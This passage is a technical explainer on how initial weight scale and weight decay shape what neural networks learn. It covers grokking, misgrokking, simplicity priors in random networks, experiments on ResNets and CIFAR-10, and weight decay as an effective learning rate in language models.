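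Boursier and colleagues also trained networks of 100 neurons on similar data with five inputs and λ = 10⁻⁵. With a small α, the effective rank of the first layer fell within 1,000 passes through the data. With a large α, it stayed near 5 until about 10 million passes, long after the network had fitted the data. The small-α runs ended with fewer neuron directions but larger norms than the large-α runs. It is an open question how far ordinary networks end from the minimum norm, though Boursier and colleagues suspect that the excess is usually small.

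## Large initial weights with weak weight decay: delayed generalisation

In the three-weight model and the product model, weight decay for a time t reduced the leftover as much as multiplying the initial weights by exp(−λt). A network with large initial weights and weak weight decay can therefore soon reach a perfect fit of the kind that large initial weights favour, and much later in the same run reach one of the kind that small initial weights favour. If only the later fit predicts well, test performance improves long after the network has fitted its training data. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 in networks learning arithmetic.

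### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 50 + 60 is 13 modulo 97. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to add numbers modulo 97, using 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs. They used full-batch gradient descent with cross-entropy loss and weight decay λ = 10⁻⁴. After a million steps, training accuracy was 100% but test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% at around ten million steps. At their learning rate of 0.002, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by 18% over the first million steps and by 86% over ten million.

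They then multiplied the standard initialisation by factors α from 1 to 100 and set the second layer to zero so that the initial output was always zero. The jump came later as α increased and earlier as λ increased. But when λ exceeded a fairly low threshold, the penalty outweighed the data loss and training accuracy eventually collapsed.

Liu and colleagues explain such delays by a "Goldilocks zone", a narrow range of weight norms in which networks generalise well. A network takes longer to reach this range if its weights start with a larger norm or decay more slowly. Lyu and colleagues object that a homogeneous network can classify inputs the same way at any norm, so the norm can matter only through its effect on training.

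### Two solutions in one run

The diagonal linear network makes this effect easy to calculate. Its slopes are βᵢ = w₊ᵢ² − w₋ᵢ², and all its weights start at α. With weight decay, gradient flow obeys

dw₊ᵢ/dt = −2gᵢw₊ᵢ − λw₊ᵢ  and  dw₋ᵢ/dt = +2gᵢw₋ᵢ − λw₋ᵢ

The new terms multiply every weight by exp(−λt). The slopes keep the form 2α² sinh(Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ), with α exp(−λt) in place of α. So whenever the network fits the data, its slopes are nearly those that an initial scale of α exp(−λt) would have produced without weight decay.

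Take the earlier example 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, with α = 10 and λ = 0.001. The last two columns give the error on the new input (0, 1) under two possible true rules:

| Time | α exp(−λt) | Slopes (β₁, β₂) | Error if the true slopes are (1, 0) | Error if the true slopes are (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2,303 | 1 | (0.80, 0.39) | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 4,605 | 0.1 | (0.95, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
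| 6,908 | 0.01 | (0.995, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The network fits its training example to within 0.001 in every row. For the first 2,300 units of time, the weights shrink about tenfold while the slopes hardly change. The slopes then move to the sparse solution, which improves predictions if the true rule is sparse and makes them much worse otherwise.

### The transition at (1/λ) log α

Lyu and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth homogeneous networks whose output starts at zero, in the limit of large α and small λ. While α exp(−λt) is large, the network is in the kernel regime, and its weights stay close to α exp(−λt) times their initial direction. Earlier proofs about the kernel regime required the weights to stay near their starting values, which fails here because the norm falls so far. Lyu and colleagues instead divide the weights by α exp(−λt) and show that the rescaled weights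 hardly move. This argument breaks down when α exp(−λt) falls to about 1, which happens at

t = (1/λ) log α

Let c be any number between 0 and 1. If α is large enough, then at 1 − c times this time the network still makes nearly the same predictions as a kernel method. With a classification loss, that method is the maximum-margin classifier on the features fixed at initialisation, and with the squared loss it is the minimum-norm fit on those features. By 1 + c times this time, the network has passed through a point that nearly meets the first-order conditions for the largest normalised margin or, with the squared loss, for the smallest weight norm among perfect fits. Since c can be arbitrarily small, the transition takes up a shrinking fraction of this time as α grows, which is why test accuracy seems to jump.

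The formula also shows that the delay is more sensitive to weight decay than to the initial scale. Weight decay sets the rate at which the weights shrink, so doubling λ halves the delay. The initial scale sets how far they have to shrink, so doubling α adds only (log 2)/λ, the time it takes to halve the weights once. With α = 100 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the transition comes at about 46,000. Doubling λ brings it forward to 23,000, while doubling α postpones it to 53,000. Doubling the delay by changing α alone would require raising α to 10,000.

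*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests the dependence on λ, again with addition modulo 97 and with ten runs at each setting. The delays below are approximate and start when the network has memorised its training data:

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking | Delay after memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 |
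| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 990 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the delay fell about twelvefold, close to the tenfold drop the formula predicts. The same scaling gives a delay of about 120,000 steps at λ = 0.01, so those runs may have ended too early. At λ = 2 and above, the decay was too strong for reliable learning. The range of λ in which every run grokked spanned only a factor of ten.

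Lyu and colleagues also tested their theory on matrix completion. They trained a factorised model on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table, which has rank one. The theory predicts that in the kernel regime the model fits the known entries and fills in zero everywhere else. With α = 10, λ = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.1, the training loss reached its minimum in about ten steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, which is the right order of magnitude. The formula describes the limit of large α, so it need not be exact at α = 10.

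### Sliding along the set of perfect fits

Large initial weights make the first solution a kernel solution, but the two phases do not depend on that. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, start from any fixed initial weights and let λ approach zero. Over any fixed stretch of time, the path then approaches the one that gradient flow would take without weight decay, and ends near a perfect fit. The second phase takes place over times of order 1/λ. Measured in units of s = λt, it follows

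dw/ds = −P(w)w

where P(w)w is the part of the weight vector that points along the set of perfect fits. In the three-weight model, this is the leftover. The weights slide along the set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest, and they approach points that meet the first-order conditions for the smallest norm on it. Such a point may be only a local minimum of the norm.

The theorem requires a smooth loss and weights that stay bounded when there is no weight decay. Near the point where the first phase ends, the perfect fits must form a smooth surface, and the loss must curve upwards in every direction that leads off it. These conditions exclude ReLU networks. They also exclude classifiers that separate their training data, because the weights of those classifiers grow without limit. Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers classification, but it requires a homogeneous network and a large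 α, and it does not describe what happens after the transition.

A falling norm need not change a model's predictions. In the product model with x = y = 1, gradient flow from (1, 6) ended near (0.17, 5.92), where the sum of squares is 35. Weight decay with λ = 0.01 then moves the weights along the curve ab = 1 and reduces the sum of squares to about 5 after 100 units of time, but the model still computes practically the same function. Boursier and colleagues therefore call their theorem a pure optimisation result. They connect it to grokking through the common observation that smaller norms go with better generalisation.

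Their matrix experiment was consistent with that observation. They took a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, hid half of its entries and trained two factors of width 10 with λ = 0.001. The training loss was close to zero by time 1, when the product of the factors still had many large singular values. From about time 100, all but three began to decay, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix. A ReLU network with 100 neurons behaved similarly on ten points from a curve made of three ReLUs, although the theorem does not cover this case. It first fitted the points with a curve that generalised badly, and much later reached a simpler fit with few kinks.

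Musat proves a closely related result for the squared loss by looking at the direction of the gradient. Near the set of weights that fit the data perfectly, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set. It can pull the weights back to the set but hardly moves them along it, so that movement comes mainly from weight decay. The proof assumes gradient flow, vanishing weight decay and a smooth network with at least as many weights as equations.

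Musat checked this on small ReLU networks that learned modular addition, by comparing each training update with the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest while keeping a perfect fit to the training data. The two directions matched most closely during grokking. Musat then replaced training with a simulation in which the second layer always has the smallest weights that fit the data and the first layer moves to reduce the total norm. On addition modulo 37, the training loss was exactly zero from the first step, but test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The first layer learned to arrange the numbers around circles, which lets a network add them by adding angles. In this simulation, norm reduction was enough to produce both the delay and the useful features.

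### Misgrokking

In the last column of the table for 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, the error rises as the weights shrink. Lyu and colleagues produced the same reversal in a classifier and called it misgrokking. They used diagonal linear networks, where the early bias favours the largest margin relative to the ℓ2 norm of the slopes and the late bias favours the largest relative to the ℓ1 norm.

One experiment on ordinary grokking trained a network on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs each, only three of which affected the label. The accompanying bounds suggest that, ignoring constants, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of 100 examples and the ℓ2 solution on the order of 300,000. The network quickly fitted the training set but at first predicted test examples badly. Its test accuracy later jumped to 100%.

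For misgrokking, the label depended on a random direction involving all the inputs, with a wide gap between the two classes. Trained on 32 examples, the network soon reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test data. After much longer training, its training accuracy was still 100%, but its test accuracy had dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance level. The ℓ2 solution can combine weak evidence from many inputs, whereas the ℓ1 solution relies mainly on a few inputs that each carry little information about the label.

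For given slopes, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is the slopes' ℓ1 norm, so the late bias favours a smaller weight norm relative to the margin. Here that bias destroyed a good classifier. A small norm therefore does not guarantee good generalisation, even when the network fits its training data perfectly and the solution is simple in the sense of being sparse. Weight decay causes grokking when the late bias suits the data, and misgrokking when the early bias does.

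### Grokking without weight decay

Several experiments show that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on 90% of the pairs for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, the squared loss and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking with a rising norm and no weight decay, in modular arithmetic with the Adam optimiser.

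Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to slow feature learning. A network in the kernel regime first fits the training data using its initial features, and it generalises only once those features have changed. They studied this in a network with D inputs, trained to compute the square of a weighted sum of those inputs. The network would need on the order of D² examples to learn this with its initial features, but a number proportional to D could be enough if it learned new ones. Grokking is possible when the number of examples lies between the two. The network began by fitting a linear function to the data, which raised the test loss, and its weights turned towards the right direction only later.

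Multiplying the network's output by a constant separated the effect of the kernel regime from that of the weight norm. A large constant lengthened the delay and a small one removed it, without any change to the initial weights. Scaling the output also controlled the delay on handwritten digits, where Liu and colleagues had induced grokking by enlarging the initial weights, and in a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW. The initial norm thus seems to matter because it puts the network in the kernel regime. In the network that learned a square, initial features that suited the task less well led to a longer delay but a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn better ones.

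Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay, which seems to contradict these results. The disagreement is probably about what counts as fitting the data. Without weight decay, gradient flow on the squared loss stops at a perfect fit, so the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained must have learned their features while some training error remained, and their paper does describe the early memorisation as imperfect.

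With the cross-entropy loss, training can keep increasing the normalised margin after the network classifies every training example correctly. Lyu and colleagues repeated their modular-addition experiment without weight decay (λ = 0), raising the learning rate as the loss fell to speed up this later phase of training. They measured time as the sum of the learning rates. Test accuracy did reach 100%, but it rose gradually between times of about 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. With λ = 10⁻⁴, it had jumped at a time of about 20,000. In this setting, the network therefore needs weight decay to generalise within a practical training time.

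Rounding errors can stop such a run long before that. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) examined networks trained without weight decay on arithmetic modulo 113. The cross-entropy loss compares the exponential of the correct output with the sum of the exponentials of all outputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, so a wrong answer no longer affects the sum once the correct output exceeds its output by about 16. When no wrong answer affects the sum, the computed loss is exactly zero and the correct output no longer receives a gradient.

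Test accuracy stopped improving when these errors set in. The errors appeared later with 64-bit arithmetic and earlier with 16-bit arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive outputs. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs grokked without weight decay, although their test accuracy had stayed at chance with the ordinary loss. Their norms rose substantially as they grokked.

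The outputs grow so large because, once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon pointed largely in the direction of this scaling, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. When they removed this component from every SGD step, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. They conclude that the main roles of weight decay in grokking are to limit this scaling and to prevent rounding errors.

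This explanation is compatible with a bias towards small norm relative to the margin. In a homogeneous network whose norm can hardly change, the loss can keep falling only if the normalised margin improves. Removing the growth component may therefore lead to the same kind of solution as weight decay, but sooner. However, the explanation counts against the idea that the raw norm has to fall.

Still, the raw norm is often a good predictor of when grokking happens. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width but with different activations and regularisation grokked at norms that varied by only about 15%. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found an even narrower range in modular arithmetic, then tested whether the norm was a cause by holding it above the usual value. The networks still grokked, but later, so there is no threshold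 that the norm must cross. Changing the norm altered the time to grok by a factor of about 19, compared with about 2 for the learning rate.

Weight decay can also keep a network from losing a solution it has found. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a fully connected network that grokked without weight decay, then lost its test accuracy as its weight norm kept rising. An otherwise identical network with a weight decay of 0.01 kept its accuracy. But in misgrokking, weight decay caused the loss of accuracy, so a late collapse alone is not enough to tell whether the decay was too strong or too weak.

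### Description length during grokking

If the generalising solution is simpler than the memorising one, it should have a shorter description. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, estimated the description length of small transformers throughout training on arithmetic modulo 113. Compressing the raw weights gives a poor estimate, because most of their digits are noise from the random initialisation and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore rounded the weights and replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, as coarsely as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. They then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. The compressed size plus the fixed length of the decompression program is an upper bound on the simplified network's Kolmogorov complexity.

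When DeMoss and colleagues trained networks with their regularisation method, the compressed size rose while the networks memorised their training data and fell as they began to generalise. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. Zhang, Li and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in effective degree, in a run where the weight norm only rose. DeMoss and colleagues regard a small norm as one way for a network to be simple, but not enough to explain grokking. Weight decay limits the size of each weight, but a small weight can still store information in its finer digits.

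However, their regularisation method directly encourages some of this fall. Besides weight decay, it adds noise to the weights, which makes their finer digits useless, and penalises a smooth version of the rank, which makes low-rank approximation more effective. A cruder estimate that only rounded the weights still rose and fell with the full method, but with weight decay alone it did not clearly do so on addition and subtraction. The evidence that description length falls during grokking is therefore strongest for networks trained to be compressible.

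DeMoss and colleagues also used the compressed sizes in a theorem that gives an upper bound on test error from training error and description length. None of the compressed networks was small enough for the bound to be informative, even those with perfect test accuracy. The measurements support a link between shorter descriptions and better generalisation on these tasks, but do not explain why accuracy was as high as it was.

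## Whether a trained network still depends on its initial scale

Weight decay can erase the effects of a large initial scale, but grokking shows that this may take far longer than fitting the data. Whether an ordinary training run lasts long enough has to be tested experimentally. The result is also relevant to another explanation of why networks find simple functions, which is that networks with random weights are already more likely to compute simple functions before training begins.

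### Simple functions in random networks

A network with randomly drawn weights computes some function f. The probability of drawing weights that produce f, P(f), is the network's prior over functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured this prior for ReLU networks in 2018 and found that it falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied tanh networks, where they could vary the strength of this preference for simple functions.

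Mingard and colleagues used Boolean functions of seven bits. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each possible input, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ functions. They drew 100 million sets of random weights for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons, recorded the string that each set produced, and measured its Lempel-Ziv complexity. Some simple functions came up repeatedly, whereas 100 million draws would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. In his thesis, Mingard reports that a function's probability is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. For seven bits, this rule gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%.

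The preference for simple functions has to be strong to make a difference, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If P(f) falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of functions with complexity K grows as 2^(0.2K). Functions of complexity 120 are then, together, about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20.

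A simple model of training is to draw random weights repeatedly until the network fits the training set. The probability of ending up with any particular function that fits is then proportional to its prior. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a probability of about 0.9⁶⁴, or 0.1%, of fitting 64 random examples. Its prior would have to be about 850 times that of the true function for the two to be equally likely results.

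Mingard and colleagues used this reasoning to predict how complex the learned functions would be. They compared the predictions with networks trained by a variant of SGD from 1,000 random starts, each stopped when it first fitted its data. The predictions captured the main trends, although the calculation does not account for SGD. In the published version of the paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, they conclude that this prior, together with structure in the data, is a key to the success of deep networks.

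### Order and chaos

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. In a deep tanh network with a small initialisation scale α, the activity produced by two different inputs becomes more similar with each layer. Physicists call this the ordered regime. With a large α, the network is in the chaotic regime, where small differences grow with each layer and two similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs. In the limit of infinite width, depth and α, the outputs for different inputs are independent, so every function is equally likely and the preference for simplicity disappears.

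At α = 8, well short of that limit, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target was simple, networks that started from α = 1 made far fewer errors than those that started from α = 8. The function that networks from α = 1 learned most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas networks from α = 8 usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

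Raising α also increased the test error of fully connected tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though every network fitted its training images perfectly.

Order and chaos describe the functions a network computes before training, while the kernel and rich regimes describe how much its features change during training. In a two-class ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights by α leaves the sign of every output unchanged, so the prior P(f) is the same at every scale, but α can still move the network between the rich and kernel regimes. In the experiments on Boolean functions, the prior of ReLU networks also barely changed with α.

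An infinitely wide network in the kernel regime can be ordered or chaotic. In the deep chaotic limit, its tangent kernel is the same for every pair of different inputs, so the network has no basis for generalising from one input to its neighbours. In a finite tanh network, raising α may change both the prior and the amount of feature learning, so a rise in test error could come from either or both.

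### Ten seeds, five optimisers and 25 scales

Das and colleagues tested directly whether the initial scale still matters after training. They trained ResNet-9, an image classifier with 6.6 million weights, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The main experiment combined 25 values of α, from 0.1 to 2.5, with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, giving 6,250 runs. Each run lasted 300 epochs (passes through the training images), with a learning rate that fell gradually from 0.001. They kept the version of the network from each run that had the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

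With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, average test accuracy was 85.0% at α = 0.1 but 58.6% at α = 2.5. The networks fit their training data almost equally well, with average training accuracy of at least 99.5% across the whole range. Larger initial weights also led to larger final weight norms.

Test accuracy depended much less on α with the other optimisers. Das and colleagues measured this dependence by the spread, the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across the scales. At a batch size of 128, the spread was 26.5 for SGD, 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Weight decay does not explain the difference, because Adam had none and AdamW's λ of 10⁻⁴ would have shrunk the weights by only about half a percent over the run. Momentum reduced SGD's spread from 22.8 to 10.9 at a batch size of 16, but barely reduced it at 128.

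Keeping the version with the lowest validation loss complicates some comparisons. At a batch size of 16, Adam reached its lowest validation loss after about six epochs, before it had fitted the training data. But the difference between optimisers remained at the end of training. At a batch size of 128, final validation accuracy differed between α = 0.1 and α = 2.5 by about 24 points with SGD and about 2 points with Adam.

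Training for longer barely changed the spread across initialisation scales. Das and colleagues ran SGD for 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, using one seed and five scales. The spread was 21.9 points at a batch size of 16 and about 26 at 128, almost the same as after 300 epochs.

An L2 penalty had a much larger effect. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, the spread in accuracy was 23.8 points without the penalty and 0.3 with λ = 0.01. The penalty raised accuracy only from 88.1% to 88.6% when the network started at α = 0.1, but from 64.3% to 88.4% when it started at α = 2.5. This is the clearest evidence in the study that weight decay can substitute for a small initialisation in a real image classifier.

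Das and colleagues also tried a standard recipe for training ResNets, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, λ = 0.0005 and randomly flipped and cropped images. At a batch size of 128, accuracy was 94.2% whether training started at α = 0.1 or α = 2.5, a spread of 0.0. They tested only these two scales, and the recipe changes several things at once. Random flipping and cropping alone reduced the spread at the low learning rate from 26.5 to 18.9.

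Losing the dependence on α does not guarantee the best accuracy. With the same altered images, Adam's accuracy varied by only about half a point across initial scales, but it was about 89%, five points below the standard recipe. SGD with a low learning rate can also beat Adam if α is well chosen. At a batch size of 16, it scored 88.1% from α = 0.1, more than Adam did from any of the five scales that Das and colleagues list.

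The deeper networks, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, often did not fit the training data with SGD at large α and a batch size of 128, so their spreads of 24.2 and 20.4 points are partly due to failed training.

### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how far a network has moved on from its start. They propose three "clocks" instead, each of which adds up the strength of one process over all training steps:

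| Process | Clock |
|---|---|
| Noise from small batches in SGD | (1/b) Σ η² |
| Weight decay | λ Σ η |
| Rescaled steps in adaptive optimisers such as Adam | Σ η |

Here b is the batch size and η is the learning rate at each step.

The product model shows where these come from. Gradient flow conserves its imbalance a² − b², where a and b are now the two weights. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. One step of gradient descent changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. When we square these and subtract, the terms proportional to η cancel, which leaves

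new imbalance = (1 − η²g²) × old imbalance

The imbalance therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to η², which becomes negligible as the steps get smaller. Random batches make g fluctuate, with a variance inversely proportional to the batch size. The part of η²g² due to this noise, summed over steps, gives the first clock. Weight decay multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it multiplies the imbalance by (1 − ηλ)², which gives the second clock. Adam divides the two gradients by different numbers, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel and the imbalance can change much faster.

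These rates differ greatly at small learning rates. If g² averages 1 and η = 0.001, noise alone takes about 2.3 million steps to shrink the imbalance tenfold, while weight decay with λ = 0.01 takes about 115,000. At η = 0.01, noise alone takes about 23,000 steps.

The adaptive clock measures how far the imbalance could move, but the imbalance sometimes moves less. Das and colleagues ran Adam on the product model from (1, 6), using the full dataset at each step. The imbalance went from −35 to only about −27 in 5,000 steps because the gradient vanished as the model fitted its data. When they used small batches with conflicting targets, the gradient never vanished for long and the imbalance shrank to about zero.

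### The clocks against the measurements

The reported spreads allow a check of the first clock. These are the runs with plain SGD and no L2 penalty. The clock values follow Das and colleagues in ignoring the gradual fall in the learning rate:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | SGD clock | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
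| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

The spread falls as the clock value rises, apart from one small reversal. The last two rows are the strongest evidence, because they have similar clock values and spreads despite very different batch sizes and learning rates. Allowing for the falling learning rate would reduce the clock values for the 300-epoch runs by about 60% but leave the rows in the same order.

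The clock also explains why 5,000 epochs made so little difference. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, it would take nearly two million epochs to reach 4.7. Even that may be an underestimate, because gradient noise fades once the network fits every example, but the clock does not slow down.

For weight decay, the match is rougher:

| Batch size | Learning rate | λ | Weight decay clock | Spread (points) |
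|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3.75 | 6.6 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

The first two rows agree well, although their learning rates differ tenfold. The last two have the same clock value but different spreads, perhaps because noise also reduced the spread in the final row, where the SGD clock is 100 times as high as in the row above. Noise does not explain why the spread is 2.8 at a clock value of 7.5 but only 0.9 at 4.7. However, these runs used a single seed, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The clock seems good enough to predict whether the initial scale will mostly stop mattering, but not how much spread will remain.

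The adaptive clock is the least well tested. Adam's spread was 1.6 points at a batch size of 16, 4.3 at 128 and 5.3 at 256, where the clock values were about 750, 94 and 47 respectively. The spread fell as the clock value rose, as predicted. But every Adam run started at a learning rate of 0.001, and smaller batches mean more steps per epoch, so a simple count of steps would have predicted the same order.

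Das and colleagues also measured how strongly validation accuracy depended on α during training. When they plotted this dependence against the clocks instead of epochs, the curves for different batch sizes roughly coincided, for both SGD and Adam. They derived the clocks for linear networks but ran the experiments on nonlinear ones, so they present the clocks as organising principles.

### Does the random network's preference survive?

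Das and colleagues conclude that the bias toward simple solutions that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the randomly initialised network. In their experiments, accuracy depended on happening to choose a good α only when the trained network still depended on its initial scale. The other runs generalised about equally well from every start.

Mingard and colleagues wrote before this study, but they could reasonably reply, based on their results, that changing α in these networks hardly changes the prior. ResNets normally use ReLUs, and the prior of a ReLU network barely depends on α. ResNets also contain batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights just before it. Networks that start at α = 0.1 and α = 2.5 should therefore compute functions of similar complexity before training. If so, a network can lose its dependence on initial scale during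 training and still keep its initial bias toward simple functions.

The initial scale still affects training. If multiplying the weights by c leaves the output unchanged, it makes the gradient c times smaller, so each step is c² times smaller relative to the weights. Going from α = 0.1 to α = 2.5 shrinks the first relative steps by a factor of 625. The poor accuracy at large α may therefore come from training that barely changes the weights' direction, as in the kernel regime, rather than from a more complex set of initial functions. Das and colleagues acknowledge that batch normalisation partly removes the scale's effect on the network's output but not its effect on the optimiser. They also tried layer normalisation and found a spread of 15.2 points at a batch size of 128, but layer normalisation cancels the scale of the weights in much the same way.

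Mingard and colleagues also separate why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better, and offer the prior as an answer only to the first question. Even at α = 2.5 and a batch size of 128, ResNet-9 averaged 58.6%, far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A function picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the training set would do no better than guessing. The prior could therefore explain most of the improvement from 10% to 58.6%, and the training procedure could explain the further improvement to 94.2%. In support of this division, Mingard and colleagues note that Gaussian processes corresponding to infinitely wide random networks generalise nearly as well as trained networks, without using SGD.

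However, this reply makes the differences in test accuracy harder to explain. If the prior is nearly the same at every α, and SGD picks among perfect fits roughly in proportion to it, then test accuracy should also be nearly the same at every α, but it varied by 26 points. Mingard and colleagues allow for smaller corrections from the details of training, and mention differences of up to 5 points between batch sizes, but 26 points is hard to call small. The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the prior alone determines what a trained network learns. Mingard already limits the claim in the thesis, writing that optimisers approximate random sampling in wide networks and that feature learning appears where the approximation fails.

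Neither set of experiments shows what happens to networks with a chaotic start under strong regularisation. In the tanh experiments on photographs, Mingard and colleagues used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 32, and stopped training as soon as the network fitted its data. Das and colleagues found that networks trained with SGD under similar conditions still depend on their initial scale. Weight decay or a higher learning rate might have reduced the harm from a large α, although several other optimisers gave broadly similar results on Boolean functions. A better test would start deep tanh networks without normalisation from both regimes, then apply enough weight decay to erase the initial scale. If networks with chaotic starts still learned more complex functions, the prior's effect would have persisted in a way that the CIFAR-10 experiments could not detect.

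## Weight decay and initial scale in language models

Das and colleagues trained their image classifiers on the same images hundreds of times, and the classifiers fitted those images almost perfectly. A large language model is usually trained on its pretraining text only once. It learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is often unpredictable, so it never fits the text exactly. Weight decay therefore cannot work here by choosing among perfect fits. Developers still use it, typically in AdamW with λ = 0.1.

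In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and helps only by changing how training proceeds. In their conclusion, they soften "never useful" to "seldom valuable". The case for this view begins with layers whose output does not depend on the size of their weights.

### Weight decay as a learning rate

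A normalisation layer, as in the ResNets, cancels the scale of any weight vector w that feeds straight into it, so only the direction of w affects the output. The network can therefore compute the same function at any norm of w above zero, which leaves no minimum-norm fit for the L2 penalty to select.

The norm of w still affects how fast its direction changes, since each SGD step turns a longer vector less. Rescaling w doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w and, by Pythagoras' theorem, each gradient step makes w slightly longer. Without weight decay, w keeps growing and its direction changes more and more slowly.

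With weight decay, the norm settles. If the optimiser's step has length ηu, it adds η²u² to the squared norm, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two balance when ‖w‖² = ηu²/(2λ), and each step then turns the weights through an angle of

ηu/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.014 radians, or about 0.8 degrees, per step. Quadrupling λ doubles the angle. The initial norm does not appear in the formula, so α affects the speed of turning only until the balance is reached.

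Adam's steps have roughly the same size whatever the gradient, so D'Angelo and colleagues use η/‖w‖ as the effective learning rate. Only parts of a transformer are unaffected by rescaling their weights, so they tested the idea directly by training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 50,000 steps on web text. With weight decay of λ = 0.1 or 0.3, the model ended with a lower *training* loss than without decay. Training and validation loss were almost equal without decay, so there was no overfitting for weight decay to prevent.

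They then switched weight decay off and adjusted the learning rate at every step so that η/‖w‖ matched the runs with decay. The loss followed the same curve throughout. This is the best evidence for their view, since the new runs had no penalty on the weights. But it does not prove that the runs with and without decay learned the same function, because different functions can have the same average loss.

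The effective learning rate also explains the shape of the loss curve. A higher rate moves the network away from its starting point sooner but makes it more sensitive to noise from small batches. The runs with decay therefore had a higher loss than the others for much of training and a lower loss near the end, when the learning rate fell.

The substitution worked only in 32-bit arithmetic. The matched runs diverged in bfloat16, which is standard for language models but rounds much more coarsely. Runs on longer passages at a learning rate of 0.001 also diverged for all three random seeds without weight decay, and adding it prevented this. A model trained in bfloat16 may therefore need weight decay even if a different schedule could replace it in principle.

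### Equal norms and unequal test errors

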